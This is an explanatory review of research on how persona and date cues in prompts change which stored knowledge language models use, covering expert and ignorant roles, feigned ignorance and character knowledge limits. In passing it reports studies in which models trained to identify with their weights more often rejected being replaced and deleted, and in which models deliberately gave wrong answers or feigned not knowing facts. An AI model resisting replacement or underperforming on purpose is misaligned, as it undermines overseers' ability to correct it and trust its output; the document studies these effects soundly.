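# How a language model's stated identity and date affect which of its knowledge it uses

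## Stored knowledge, used knowledge and claimed knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text before a question can assign the model a role, such as a doctor, a five-year-old, another company's chatbot or a program running in 2018. The role changes the model's answers, sometimes even on facts it gives correctly without one. This matters for judging how much of a model's knowledge reaches its answers, and whether a poor answer is evidence that it lacks an ability.

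Suppose a prompt tells a model that it is a naturalist living in 1882. When a user asks what DNA is, the model answers that it has never heard of it. Without the prompt, the same model explains the double helix. The denial alone is consistent with at least three explanations. The role may have prevented the network from retrieving the fact. The network may have retrieved the fact as usual and then produced a denial because that suits the character. Or the prompt may have changed the answer for reasons that have little to do with 1882, in which case another unusual prompt would have had the same effect.

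*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with a case like this, in which a model playing Charles Darwin denies all knowledge of DNA. The prompt sets the character's limits as "No knowledge of Mendelian genetics, DNA, molecular biology, or post-1882 science" and forbids breaking character. Because the prompt names DNA, the denial is at least partly obedience to instructions. Giving the model only a name and a year would be a different treatment, and an experiment that combines these with explicit limits on knowledge can't show which caused the result.

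### How a prompt enters the answer

Developers build an AI assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, including textbooks, novels, forum arguments and old letters. Some of the writers knew their subject and others got it wrong. In post-training, developers adjust the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", rewarding helpful and accurate replies. This produces a default Assistant, the character that answers when the prompt doesn't name another.

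A system prompt is text placed before a conversation that describes what the model is and how it should behave. An identity cue is any wording in the prompt about who or what the model is, such as a role, a name or its status as an AI. The persona is the character whose voice, beliefs and abilities the output expresses. Self-conditioning means that the output depends on how the context describes the model itself, including the date on which it is running.

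In symbols, let *c* be the cue, *q* the question and *a* an answer made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The model assigns the answer a probability:

$$p(a \mid q, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid c, q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The cue does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Self-conditioning appears as a difference between p(a | q, c) and p(a | q, c′) for two cues *c* and *c′*. A single reply is one draw from the distribution, so an experimenter needs many draws, or the probabilities themselves, to measure that difference. Even a perfect measurement does not show where in the network the difference arises, because different internal processes can produce the same distribution over answers.

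### Three senses of knowing

Stored knowledge is information encoded in a model's weights. A correct answer to at least one suitable prompt shows that the model has stored a fact, if guessing doesn't explain the answer. Experimenters usually test this with forced-choice questions. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so they repeat the question in several wordings, shuffle the options and check whether the model's accuracy is clearly above 25%.

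*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer definition. It pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, two correct phrasings ("Paris" and "the city of Paris") and three wrong cities make six pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in five of them, the model's knowledge is 0.83. The result depends on whether the scores are external, such as the probability the model gives each answer, or internal, from a simple classifier applied to the network's intermediate activations.

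On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, the internal scores showed more knowledge than any external scores in all three models, by 40% on average (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These were small models, and the gap may well differ in current ones. Still, failing to answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing, and any test based on answers gives only a lower bound on what is stored. That bound depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

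Used knowledge is stored knowledge that affects a given answer, whether or not the model says so, and it has to be inferred from its effects. Sturgeon and colleagues attributed to the model a false claim that its character would have believed. They then either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a further question whose answer depended on it. Llama 3.3 70B models trained on replies in the voice of historical characters defended such claims 14.2% of the time and reasoned consistently from them 34.5% of the time. A challenge like this can lead a model to retract any statement, but the same models stood by statements that were both true today and accepted in the character's era 64.9% of the time. They often retracted the false claim while staying in character, so modern knowledge was apparently shaping replies written in a period voice.

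To test the naturalist this way, a researcher might ask whether a protein or the acid in the cell nucleus is more likely to carry heredity. A real naturalist in 1882 had little reason to prefer either, so a consistent preference for the acid would suggest that the model was using the fact about DNA.

Claimed knowledge is what a model's answers state about its knowledge, and a direct question is enough to observe it. It can differ from both stored and used knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studies a language model for classical Chinese. It compares an internal sign of factual knowledge, based on how unlikely a text is under the model, with how often the model expresses uncertainty on unfamiliar material. Over seven training checkpoints, the internal measure rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of expressed uncertainty varied between about 2% and 8% with no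 trend. The tracking set had only three items, so the result illustrates that such a gap can occur but is weak evidence of how often it does.

The model playing the naturalist has the fact stored but claims not to have it. Whether it uses the fact is an open question.

### What each explanation predicts

There are three possible explanations for the denial. The first, the access gate, is that a cue stops the network from retrieving a stored fact. The second, the expression gate, is that the network retrieves the fact as usual and the cue changes only the answer. The third, interference, is that any alteration to the prompt can change the answer, whatever the alteration means. These explanations predict different results once the test goes beyond the first question.

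| Test | Access gate | Expression gate | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is DNA?" | Denial | Denial | A worse answer, with no particular reason for a denial |
| Forced choice, with options equally plausible in 1882 | Chance | Above chance, or below it if the model avoids the right option | Somewhat lower than without the role |
| A question that turns on DNA without naming it | No trace of the fact | The fact can shape the answer | A weaker trace |
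| Facts that people knew before 1882 | Intact | Intact | Also worse |
| An equally long prompt with no date or role | The fact returns | The fact returns | The loss remains |

A score below chance is especially informative, because consistently avoiding the right option requires some information about which one it is. This inference holds only if the options are equally attractive to the character. If one wrong answer sounds Victorian and the right one sounds modern, a model with no access to the fact would also score below chance.

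Interference is a poor explanation when a model fluently denies, in period, exactly the facts that postdate 1882, but it is much more plausible when a role moves an exam score by a point or two. The two gates are harder to tell apart, because a thorough role-player could stay in character through the forced choice and the follow-up questions, and would then look from outside as if it had lost the fact. Partly for this reason, researchers also examine a model's internal activations, for example with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations to tell true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompted characters changed little about which statements such probes classified as true. A single cue could also block one fact, leave another retrievable but unspoken, and add some noise to both.

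### Why a text predictor would answer in character

There is good reason to expect a model to answer with what its character would know. People who write on the internet disagree with each other, so inferring what kind of person wrote the beginning of a document helps a model predict the rest.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the point with a toy encyclopedia. Each article comes from one author, who believes the propositions in set A, those in set B, or all of both even where they conflict. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote what. A simple classifier could nevertheless read the author's type from the network's state halfway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Andreas's general claim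 has the same two parts: language models sometimes infer approximate beliefs and goals of a text's likely author, and these inferences then drive what they write. One can put this as a sum over possible characters *k*:

$$p(a \mid q, c) = \sum_k p(k \mid q, c)\; p(a \mid q, c, k)$$

The cue shifts weight toward some characters, and the answer follows.

Andreas's examples from a version of GPT-3 show why this does not settle which gate is at work. In them, Pat predicts how a bowling ball and a leaf will fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat predicts equal speeds. When the prompt describes Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat predicts the ball will land first, then adds that this is incorrect and explains why. The model attributes the ignorance to Pat and can still use the right physics in the next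 sentence. But it is narrating someone else's mistake, which may be easier than speaking as the person who makes it.

Andreas also reports a result from TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which the most common answer online is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories pushed accuracy below 20%. The professor prompt described a wish to be truthful as well as a title, so the improvement can't be attributed to the title alone. Andreas says that such findings cover only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and that real models only approximate the idealized picture.

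Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in similar terms. The opening text sets out a part, and the model continues as someone who fits the part would. They also describe the model as a simulator of characters, an idea that had circulated on an online forum since 2022. The simulator maintains a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. On this view, the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters, so a character's ignorance does not limit the model. This is a conceptual claim that they do not measure.

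A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose cutoff falls before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which has no way to learn today's date. It will name France, the 2018 winner, as world champion. They read this as the model playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. A newer model may also name France if it is given a pretended cutoff of 2021, which is an instruction to answer as if its knowledge cutoff were earlier than it is. The two answers would then be the same, even though only the newer model has a record of Argentina's win.

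They propose telling kinds of falsehood apart by behavior. Regenerating the reply gives scattered answers if the model is making things up, but consistent ones if its weights hold wrong information. A deceptive character's answers may also be consistent, but asking in a different context tends to expose the lie. This test is of limited use for the naturalist, because a new context that drops the role also drops the cue, so the fact comes back under either gate. Their account also concerns base models, which have had only pretraining, and they leave open how well it holds after post-training.

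*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) addresses that case. Stated formally, its account is that pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about one of them, the Assistant, giving more weight to versions of the Assistant that would have replied that way and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt conditions it further at run time. Under this account, one can predict an AI assistant's behavior by considering how the Assistant persona would act.

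Much of the support comes from cases where narrow training changed a model's answers to unrelated questions. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it began to answer other questions as if in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. This makes sense if the training had shifted the network's estimate of who is speaking. It resembles the naturalist's case, with training in place of a prompt. Marks and colleagues also cite work on network internals, which found that some features are active when people in pretraining text are sarcastic or secretive, and that injecting these features makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. Marks and colleagues warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this evidence toward their view.

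As stated, the persona selection model does not require a single coherent Assistant, or one that always stays in character, and it allows post-training to teach new abilities. Anthropic's short summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, leaves open how complete the explanation is and whether it will hold as post-training grows. One awkward result for this explanation comes from a test in which Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant a task the model prefers and tails one it dislikes. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was writing as the user. Across variants of the test, the base model split about evenly. Some of the Assistant's traits carry over into text outside its own turns, and they may carry over into an assigned character too.

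An appendix by Marks and colleagues describes a case similar to the DNA problem. A network can simulate Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who feigns ignorance, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user sees the same denial either way. The first case is an expression gate. The second resembles an access gate, but only for the character, since the network may still retrieve the result while speaking as Bob. The persona selection model explains why a cue should matter, but experiments are needed to determine which gate is operating.

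### The model's picture of itself and its picture of the user

The prompts "You are a child" and "I am a child" can both lead a model to explain DNA more simply. The first changes the model's role, while the second changes its audience, which calls for simpler words even if the model still uses all its knowledge. An experiment on self-conditioning therefore has to hold the audience fixed. This can be difficult, because a prompt that places the model in 1882 may imply that the user is living in that year too.

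Some models internally distinguish their own messages from others in a conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in the Assistant's, the user's or the system's message, so that only its labeled source differed. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the internal activations distinguished the model's own message from the others, and seven of those 13 could also identify which message was theirs. Swapping a few components of the activations removed this ability in every case they edited. Accuracy stayed at or above 93% on questions about a number in the message and on simple multiplication. Recognizing authorship therefore seems separable from answering questions in general, though neither task tests recall of facts about the world.

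A language model may track who wrote a message without treating the writer's self-descriptions specially. In *Slot Machines* (2026), traits that an assistant or a user stated about themselves had mostly the same internal form as traits of third parties, and neither speaker had a privileged place. If that holds generally, a model may initially represent "I am a naturalist" much as it represents "Tom is a naturalist", and the processing that makes the self-description affect the answer may happen later.

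A persona is also different from a self-model, which is the model's beliefs about what it is. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 research agenda, argues that accounts built on shallow personas miss values that seem to persist beneath them, though it allows that models may have no functional self. Training can shift the self-model directly. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights or the running process, after filtering out every preference and value judgment. Models that had learned "I am my weights" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. However, Hao and Ho measured choices, and none of their scenarios depended on whether the model recalled a fact.

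## Roles that imply expertise or ignorance

Prompting guides often suggest starting with a line such as "You are an expert in law". If the advice works, the role brings in knowledge or skill that the default Assistant leaves out of its answers, and a role such as "You are a two-year-old" might do the opposite. Most experiments on this use exams with objective answers, so a change in score is easy to measure. It is hard to interpret, though, because either gate or plain interference could cause it.

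### The first experiments

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, added the words "If you were a ..." and a role to questions from MMLU, an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, scored highest as an expert in the subject of the question, lower as an expert in a neighboring subject, and lowest as an expert in an unrelated field. Every prompt in the comparison assigned some role, even if only "student" or "average person", so this ranking could have come from the expert role helping the model use its knowledge or from unrelated roles lowering the score. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, later listed the lack of a control prompt with no role among the field's common flaws.

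Salewski and colleagues also had ChatGPT describe 196 kinds of car as a person aged 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20. They removed the cars' names and had an image classifier match photographs to the descriptions. The classifier's accuracy was about 4% with the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% with the 20-year-old's. As a two-year-old, ChatGPT described noises and the shape of the wheels, in much the same words for every car. The role greatly changed what the model said, but the results don't show whether the network had retrieved the details it left out.

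Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing control, a prompt with no role. They tested 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer", on 2,410 MMLU questions with open-weight models from four families. No role significantly improved accuracy over that control. Most made no difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the question's own field beat roles from other fields by 0.4 percentage points. "You are talking to a lawyer" led to slightly better answers than "You are a lawyer", which would be surprising if the role supplied expertise.

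Zheng and colleagues also scored each question using only the answer from the role that had worked best on it, and accuracy rose significantly. Chance could produce such a gain even if no role helped the model use what it knows, because a model that guessed independently under each of 162 roles would almost certainly pick the right one of four options at least once. If certain roles did help with certain questions, the best role should be predictable, but most of the methods they tried for predicting it barely beat choosing a role at random.

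Other early work tested roles that have no bearing on ability. In the experiment with cars, ChatGPT's descriptions worked better when it answered as a man than as a woman. According to *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025), *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found that assigning a race to a model could change its behavior and bias its answers on reasoning tasks. A model that reasons worse in such a role may be acting out a stereotype from its training data, or the added words may have disrupted its reasoning. Telling these explanations apart requires also testing the model with added words that carry no stereotype.

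### Expert personas that lower exam scores

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) make the strongest claim that expert roles do harm, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested six open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Eight of their 12 personas were experts, such as a mathematician or a humanities scholar, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths: a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") and descriptions of about 75 and 150 tokens.

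For MMLU, Hu and colleagues showed the model five solved examples, then counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability as its answer. The model can't refuse, hedge or ramble under this method, so those behaviours can't explain a lower score. Accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and 66.3% with the longest. These headline figures seem to describe a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has a baseline of 71.7% in the fuller results.

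Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a model answers 80 two-part requests and another model grades its replies out of ten. Long expert personas raised the scores for extracting information from a text (by 0.65), explaining science (0.60) and reasoning (0.40), and also helped with writing and role-play. They lowered the scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10). The safety monitor persona also made models refuse more harmful requests. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas strengthen what post-training teaches, such as style and format, but impair recall of what the model learned in pretraining.

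The gains are less certain than the MMLU losses. Each MT-Bench category has only ten requests. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen a matching expert persona for each category, its writing score rose from 7.20 to 7.30, with an uncertainty of about half a point on each figure. In Mistral-7B, the matching expert lowered the score in all eight categories, including writing. One of their examples asks for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral correctly answers 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counts nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

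Hu and colleagues suggest that personas lower MMLU accuracy because they switch on an "instruction-following mode" at the expense of recall. Their comparisons allow a partial test of this explanation. The table gives MMLU accuracy with the model's default prompt, with an empty system prompt, averaged over all 12 personas, and with the persona matched to the subject. The two R1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

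| Model | Default | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | no default to remove | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The matched persona did better than the average persona in two models, worse in two and equally well in one, so the loss mostly doesn't depend on what the role means. That counts against any account in which the model answers with its character's knowledge, but it is compatible with the proposed instruction-following mode, since every persona is a kind of instruction. The empty system prompt fits that explanation less well, because it contains no instruction and Llama still lost 4.4 points. Plain interference can explain this loss, since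 Llama normally works with a default system prompt and removing it is also a change.

Llama's results on social science questions are an even clearer case of interference. With a helpful assistant persona, which gives no reason to avoid the right answer, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below chance. The same persona lowered accuracy by only about six points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects. A model that kept choosing one letter regardless of the question would score around 25%, so the drop more likely came from a shift in the letter probabilities than from a loss of social science knowledge.

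Some of the more detailed results conflict with the general claim that expert roles damage recall. Qwen scored the same with and without the matched expert on science (68.3%) and humanities (63.6%) questions. Its entire drop in score came from the other two subject groups, where the matched persona was the helpful assistant rather than an expert.

Hu and colleagues did not test an equally long prompt without a role or an instruction, such as a paragraph about the weather, so the greater harm from longer personas fits both explanations. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses another control that would help, a set of paraphrases of "helpful assistant". These mean about the same thing, so differences among their scores measure sensitivity to wording. A role has an effect of its own only if it changes the score more than the paraphrases do.

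Using personas selectively can avoid most of the loss. Hu and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen that reproduces the persona's style of reply, with a switch that controls whether each request uses it. The switch turned the add-on on for about 6% of MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

### Three requirements, and what a favorite color does

Luz de Araujo and colleagues start by asking what effect a role ought to have. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and let ∅ stand for no persona. The advantage of a persona is

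$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

They set three requirements. An expert in the task's field should have an advantage of zero or more. Irrelevant details, such as a name, should have no effect, which they check by taking the lowest advantage among a group of irrelevant personas. Scores should rise with relevant attributes such as education, so that a college graduate does better than someone with only primary schooling. They measure this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when the observed order matches the expected one and −1 when it is reversed.

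They tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, logic puzzles and mathematics. Some expert roles stayed the same for a whole task ("an expert in biology"). For others, a model read each question and wrote fitting roles at three levels of detail, such as an expert in physics, in classical mechanics or in elastic collisions.

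Expert roles did not significantly reduce accuracy in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, though in many of these tasks they did not significantly improve it either. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results with expert roles at the middle level of detail, which significantly improved its accuracy in 37% of tasks and never significantly reduced it. With the most specialized expert roles, Gemma-2-27B did worse in 22% of tasks and better in 11%.

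In a regression across all models and tasks, the two more detailed levels of question-specific roles produced significant gains, while the fixed and broad experts did not. This is the best evidence that an expert role can help, but such a role also gives the model information about the question. For example, "You are an expert in elastic collisions" names the relevant topic. One of the examples used to generate roles describes an expert in applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is close to an instruction for solving that task. Comparing these roles with hints that have the same content but no role ("This question is about elastic collisions") would show how much the expert role adds.

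The results for irrelevant details were much worse. The researchers gave models one of 12 names or one of six favorite colors, as in "Your favorite color is green." The worst name or color significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the problem somewhat, since random variation alone would make one name the worst. But irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average in the regression, and larger models were no more robust. Neither gate can explain this, because liking green doesn't suggest that a person knows less chemistry. Prompts with no bearing on knowledge can therefore lower accuracy as much as many roles do.

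Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes of its persona. They also tried having it answer without a persona, then revise the answer in character. These methods made models with at least 70 billion parameters less sensitive to names and colors. For smaller models, the methods increased the number of tasks on which personas hurt performance, perhaps because they lengthen the prompt.

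Results from one model may also be of little use for predicting another's behavior. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one persona attribute, such as tolerance for risk, shifted a model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of small models, where each pair was one model before and after further training. They then used the pattern of changes that training caused in one pair to predict the changes in another, adjusting only the pattern's overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, this was less accurate than assuming that training had scaled every attribute's effect equally. Rewording the prompt also made older measurements less useful. The questions concerned opinions, decisions and social judgments, so the result may not carry over to factual recall. Still, disagreements between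 studies of expert roles are less surprising if the effects depend this much on the model and the wording.

### Open-ended answers

An exam score can't show whether an expert role makes a model mention more of what it has stored. Two studies from 2026 look at longer answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and had another model grade the answers from one to five. With roles chosen to suit each question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01. The roles slightly improved advice, for instance about chest pain, but made explanations of concepts worse.

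These answers were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. In the role, the model probably included some stored knowledge that its default answers left out, though a request for a detailed technical answer might have the same effect. Accuracy stayed flat, so there is no evidence that the role helped the model correctly answer questions it had previously got wrong.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and ran each one with and without the role on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a 100-point scale, adding the role raised the score for expert depth by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but the score barely changed in Claude. Scores for the correctness of statements about the field, as judged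 by a model, rose by up to 9 points in Qwen and fell by about 5 in Claude.

Every model became worse at following explicit instructions, by 17 to 30 points. A program checked whether the models complied, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In one example, a model has to write a guideline for treating heart failure without using commas and start with a title in a set format. As a cardiologist, it writes a more expert guideline but breaks the rules. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' explanation, because if personas switched on a general instruction-following mode, we would expect models to follow such rules better. Hu and colleagues may have meant tone and style more than rules about commas, but then their "mode" needs a narrower definition before anyone can test whether it competes with recall.

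### Acting as someone who knows less

An ignorant role can lower a model's score on factual questions more than an expert role can raise it. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 80 of 100 questions and gives 76 of them by default. An expert role can add at most four, apart from lucky guesses, because it cannot supply facts the model hasn't stored. An ignorant role can remove all 76, because the model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the answer. Post-training rewards accurate replies, so the default Assistant is already close to an expert. On a problem with several steps, which tests more than stored facts, a role might raise the score by making the model write out more of its working.

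Senthil Kumar and colleagues tested whether a role could make a model perform worse, using 100 school-level word problems, each run three times. In early trials, a single sentence about a student with below-average performance produced the same output as one about an above-average student. They therefore wrote a long description of a weak student who makes careless errors, second-guesses answers and counts on fingers, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. Wrong answers are then at least partly a result of following instructions, as with the Darwin prompt that named DNA. In a further condition, the model checked whether its reply suited the student and revised it.

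| Model | No role | Weak student | Weak student, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Two of these results distinguish acting from an inability to find the answer. o1 wrote hesitant, muddled replies that a judge easily told apart from those of a strong student, but it still reached the right answer 99% of the time, so the role changed its style without impairing its calculation. Claude's replies were right 74% of the time at first and only 27% of the time after revision. In at least 47% of cases, therefore, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one while the correct answer was still in the conversation, so it could not have lost access to it.

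The other drops are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B's score, for example, fell from 75.0% to 46.3% as the weak student and did not change on revision. Its errors could be deliberate, or the long description could have disrupted such a small model's performance. The prompt also told models to label their mistakes, and one reply gives 3 + 3 + 3 as 8, marks this as a careless error and corrects it. The label suggests that the error was deliberate, but it comes after the mistake, so the model may have detected the error only after writing it. A deliberate error can also lead to unintended ones, because later steps use the wrong number. These findings may not apply to recalling a single stored fact, such as the structure of DNA, because models do arithmetic in steps.

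When Senthil Kumar and colleagues added a race to the description of the weak student, accuracy mostly went up. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to between 88% and 90% for African American, white and Hispanic students. Since the effect was so similar for all three groups, the extra description probably weakened the instruction to make mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points for African American and Hispanic students and by 3 points for white students. With only 100 questions, that gap between groups is about four problems, which is weak evidence of a stereotype.

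Luz de Araujo and colleagues' education roles are a cleaner test because they state a level of schooling and don't ask for mistakes. Accuracy rose by about 0.7 percentage points per level, or roughly 3.5 points over the five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level. Interference alone would not make accuracy rise with education, so the meaning of the role seems to matter a little, although the graduate role didn't fit the order. The model could be recalling slightly less in the less educated roles or sometimes acting ignorant. Either would produce this trend, and accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

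If a role limited recall to what its character knows, a model playing a student would miss the problems a real student misses and solve the rest. *StudentSim* (2026) describes two ways prompted models fail to do this. They solve problems beyond the student's level, or they exaggerate the student's weakness and miss problems the student would solve. GPT-5.4 did both when imitating chess players. These mismatched errors suggest a rough imitation of a weak player more than a loss of specific knowledge, though a role that restricted access to knowledge imprecisely could produce the same errors.

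## Characters who should not know something

Playing a weak student lowers a model's ability in general, but other roles rule out particular facts. Shakespeare can't have heard of smartphones, and a guard outside a closed door can't know what people are whispering behind it. These roles allow a more precise test than an exam score, because the experimenter knows in advance which facts the character lacks. If one of those facts shapes the character's answer, the model used it despite the role.

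### Training characters to profess ignorance

*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "character hallucination" for answers that show knowledge the character couldn't have. In its example, a user asks a person from ancient Rome for Python code, and the character starts writing it. The term is slightly misleading, since "hallucination" usually means a false statement and the code may be correct.

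The Character-LLM paper trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open-weight model, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. Most of the training text was invented scenes from the character's life. In fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, someone pressed the character about things outside its world and the character reacted with confusion. The Beethoven model explained how to write a quick sort (a standard sorting method) in Python when trained without these scenes, but replied that it didn't understand the question when trained with them. ChatGPT, which was only prompted to play Beethoven, also claimed not to know Python, but it then compared arranging notes to arranging "the elements in a sorting algorithm", so its answer still drew on modern computing.

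Shao and colleagues sometimes describe the training as teaching the model to forget and sometimes as teaching it to pretend not to know. They had another model grade interviews with the characters, and this method can't distinguish forgetting from pretending. But after training on fewer than 100 scenes, the characters professed ignorance even of topics that the scenes didn't cover. This is easier to explain if the model learned a general habit of denying knowledge than if it lost each fact separately.

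Later benchmarks sorted these errors by the kind of knowledge the character should have lacked. *TimeChara* (2024) tests characters at a fixed point in their own story, where an error might be Harry Potter mentioning his future wife while still in his fifth year at school. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024) separates such temporal errors from "cross-universe" ones, in which a character answers questions about another story. These categories don't explain why the model made an error. It may have misjudged what the character would know, or judged correctly and answered anyway.

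### Recognizing a limit and keeping to it

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, separate these two failures. Their benchmark has 40 real and fictional characters from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The model plays one of the 20 historical characters, and the 20 contemporary ones serve as people whom the historical characters can't have heard of. One pair is Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of a television drama. The test has three steps:

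1. As Shakespeare, the model answers the awareness question "Do you know Beth Harmon?" with yes or no. The right answer is no.
2. As Shakespeare again, it answers the compliance question "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" The five options are the true answer (the custodian at her orphanage), three false ones and "I cannot answer that question". Only the last counts as right.
3. As Beth Harmon, it answers a verification question about who taught her, which checks that the model has stored the fact.

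Han and colleagues also paired the historical characters with 30 modern concepts. These pairs have no verification step, and a compliance question might be "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the film boxer Rocky Balboa is labeled historical, so he shouldn't know what a smartphone is.

They call a case a verified parametric override if the model says "no" to the awareness question, picks the true fact in the compliance question and passes verification. If *N* counts the cases that meet the conditions in brackets, then

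$$\text{Override rate} = \frac{N(\text{no},\ \text{true fact},\ \text{verified})}{N(\text{no},\ \text{true fact})}$$

The first two columns of figures below cover both kinds of limit. The others cover only the 732 compliance questions about other characters.

| Model | Recognized the limit | Abstained | Said "no" but chose the true fact | Verified | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 60 | 47 | 78.3% |
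| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 519 | 510 | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 388 | 388 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 243 | 212 | 87.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 234 | 189 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 101 | 51 | 50.5% |

Han and colleagues conclude that these errors occur mostly because the model fails to keep to a limit it can recognize. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5, for which 510 of the 732 questions (70%) ended in a verified override. GPT-4o's override rate is similar but represents only 47 questions (6%).

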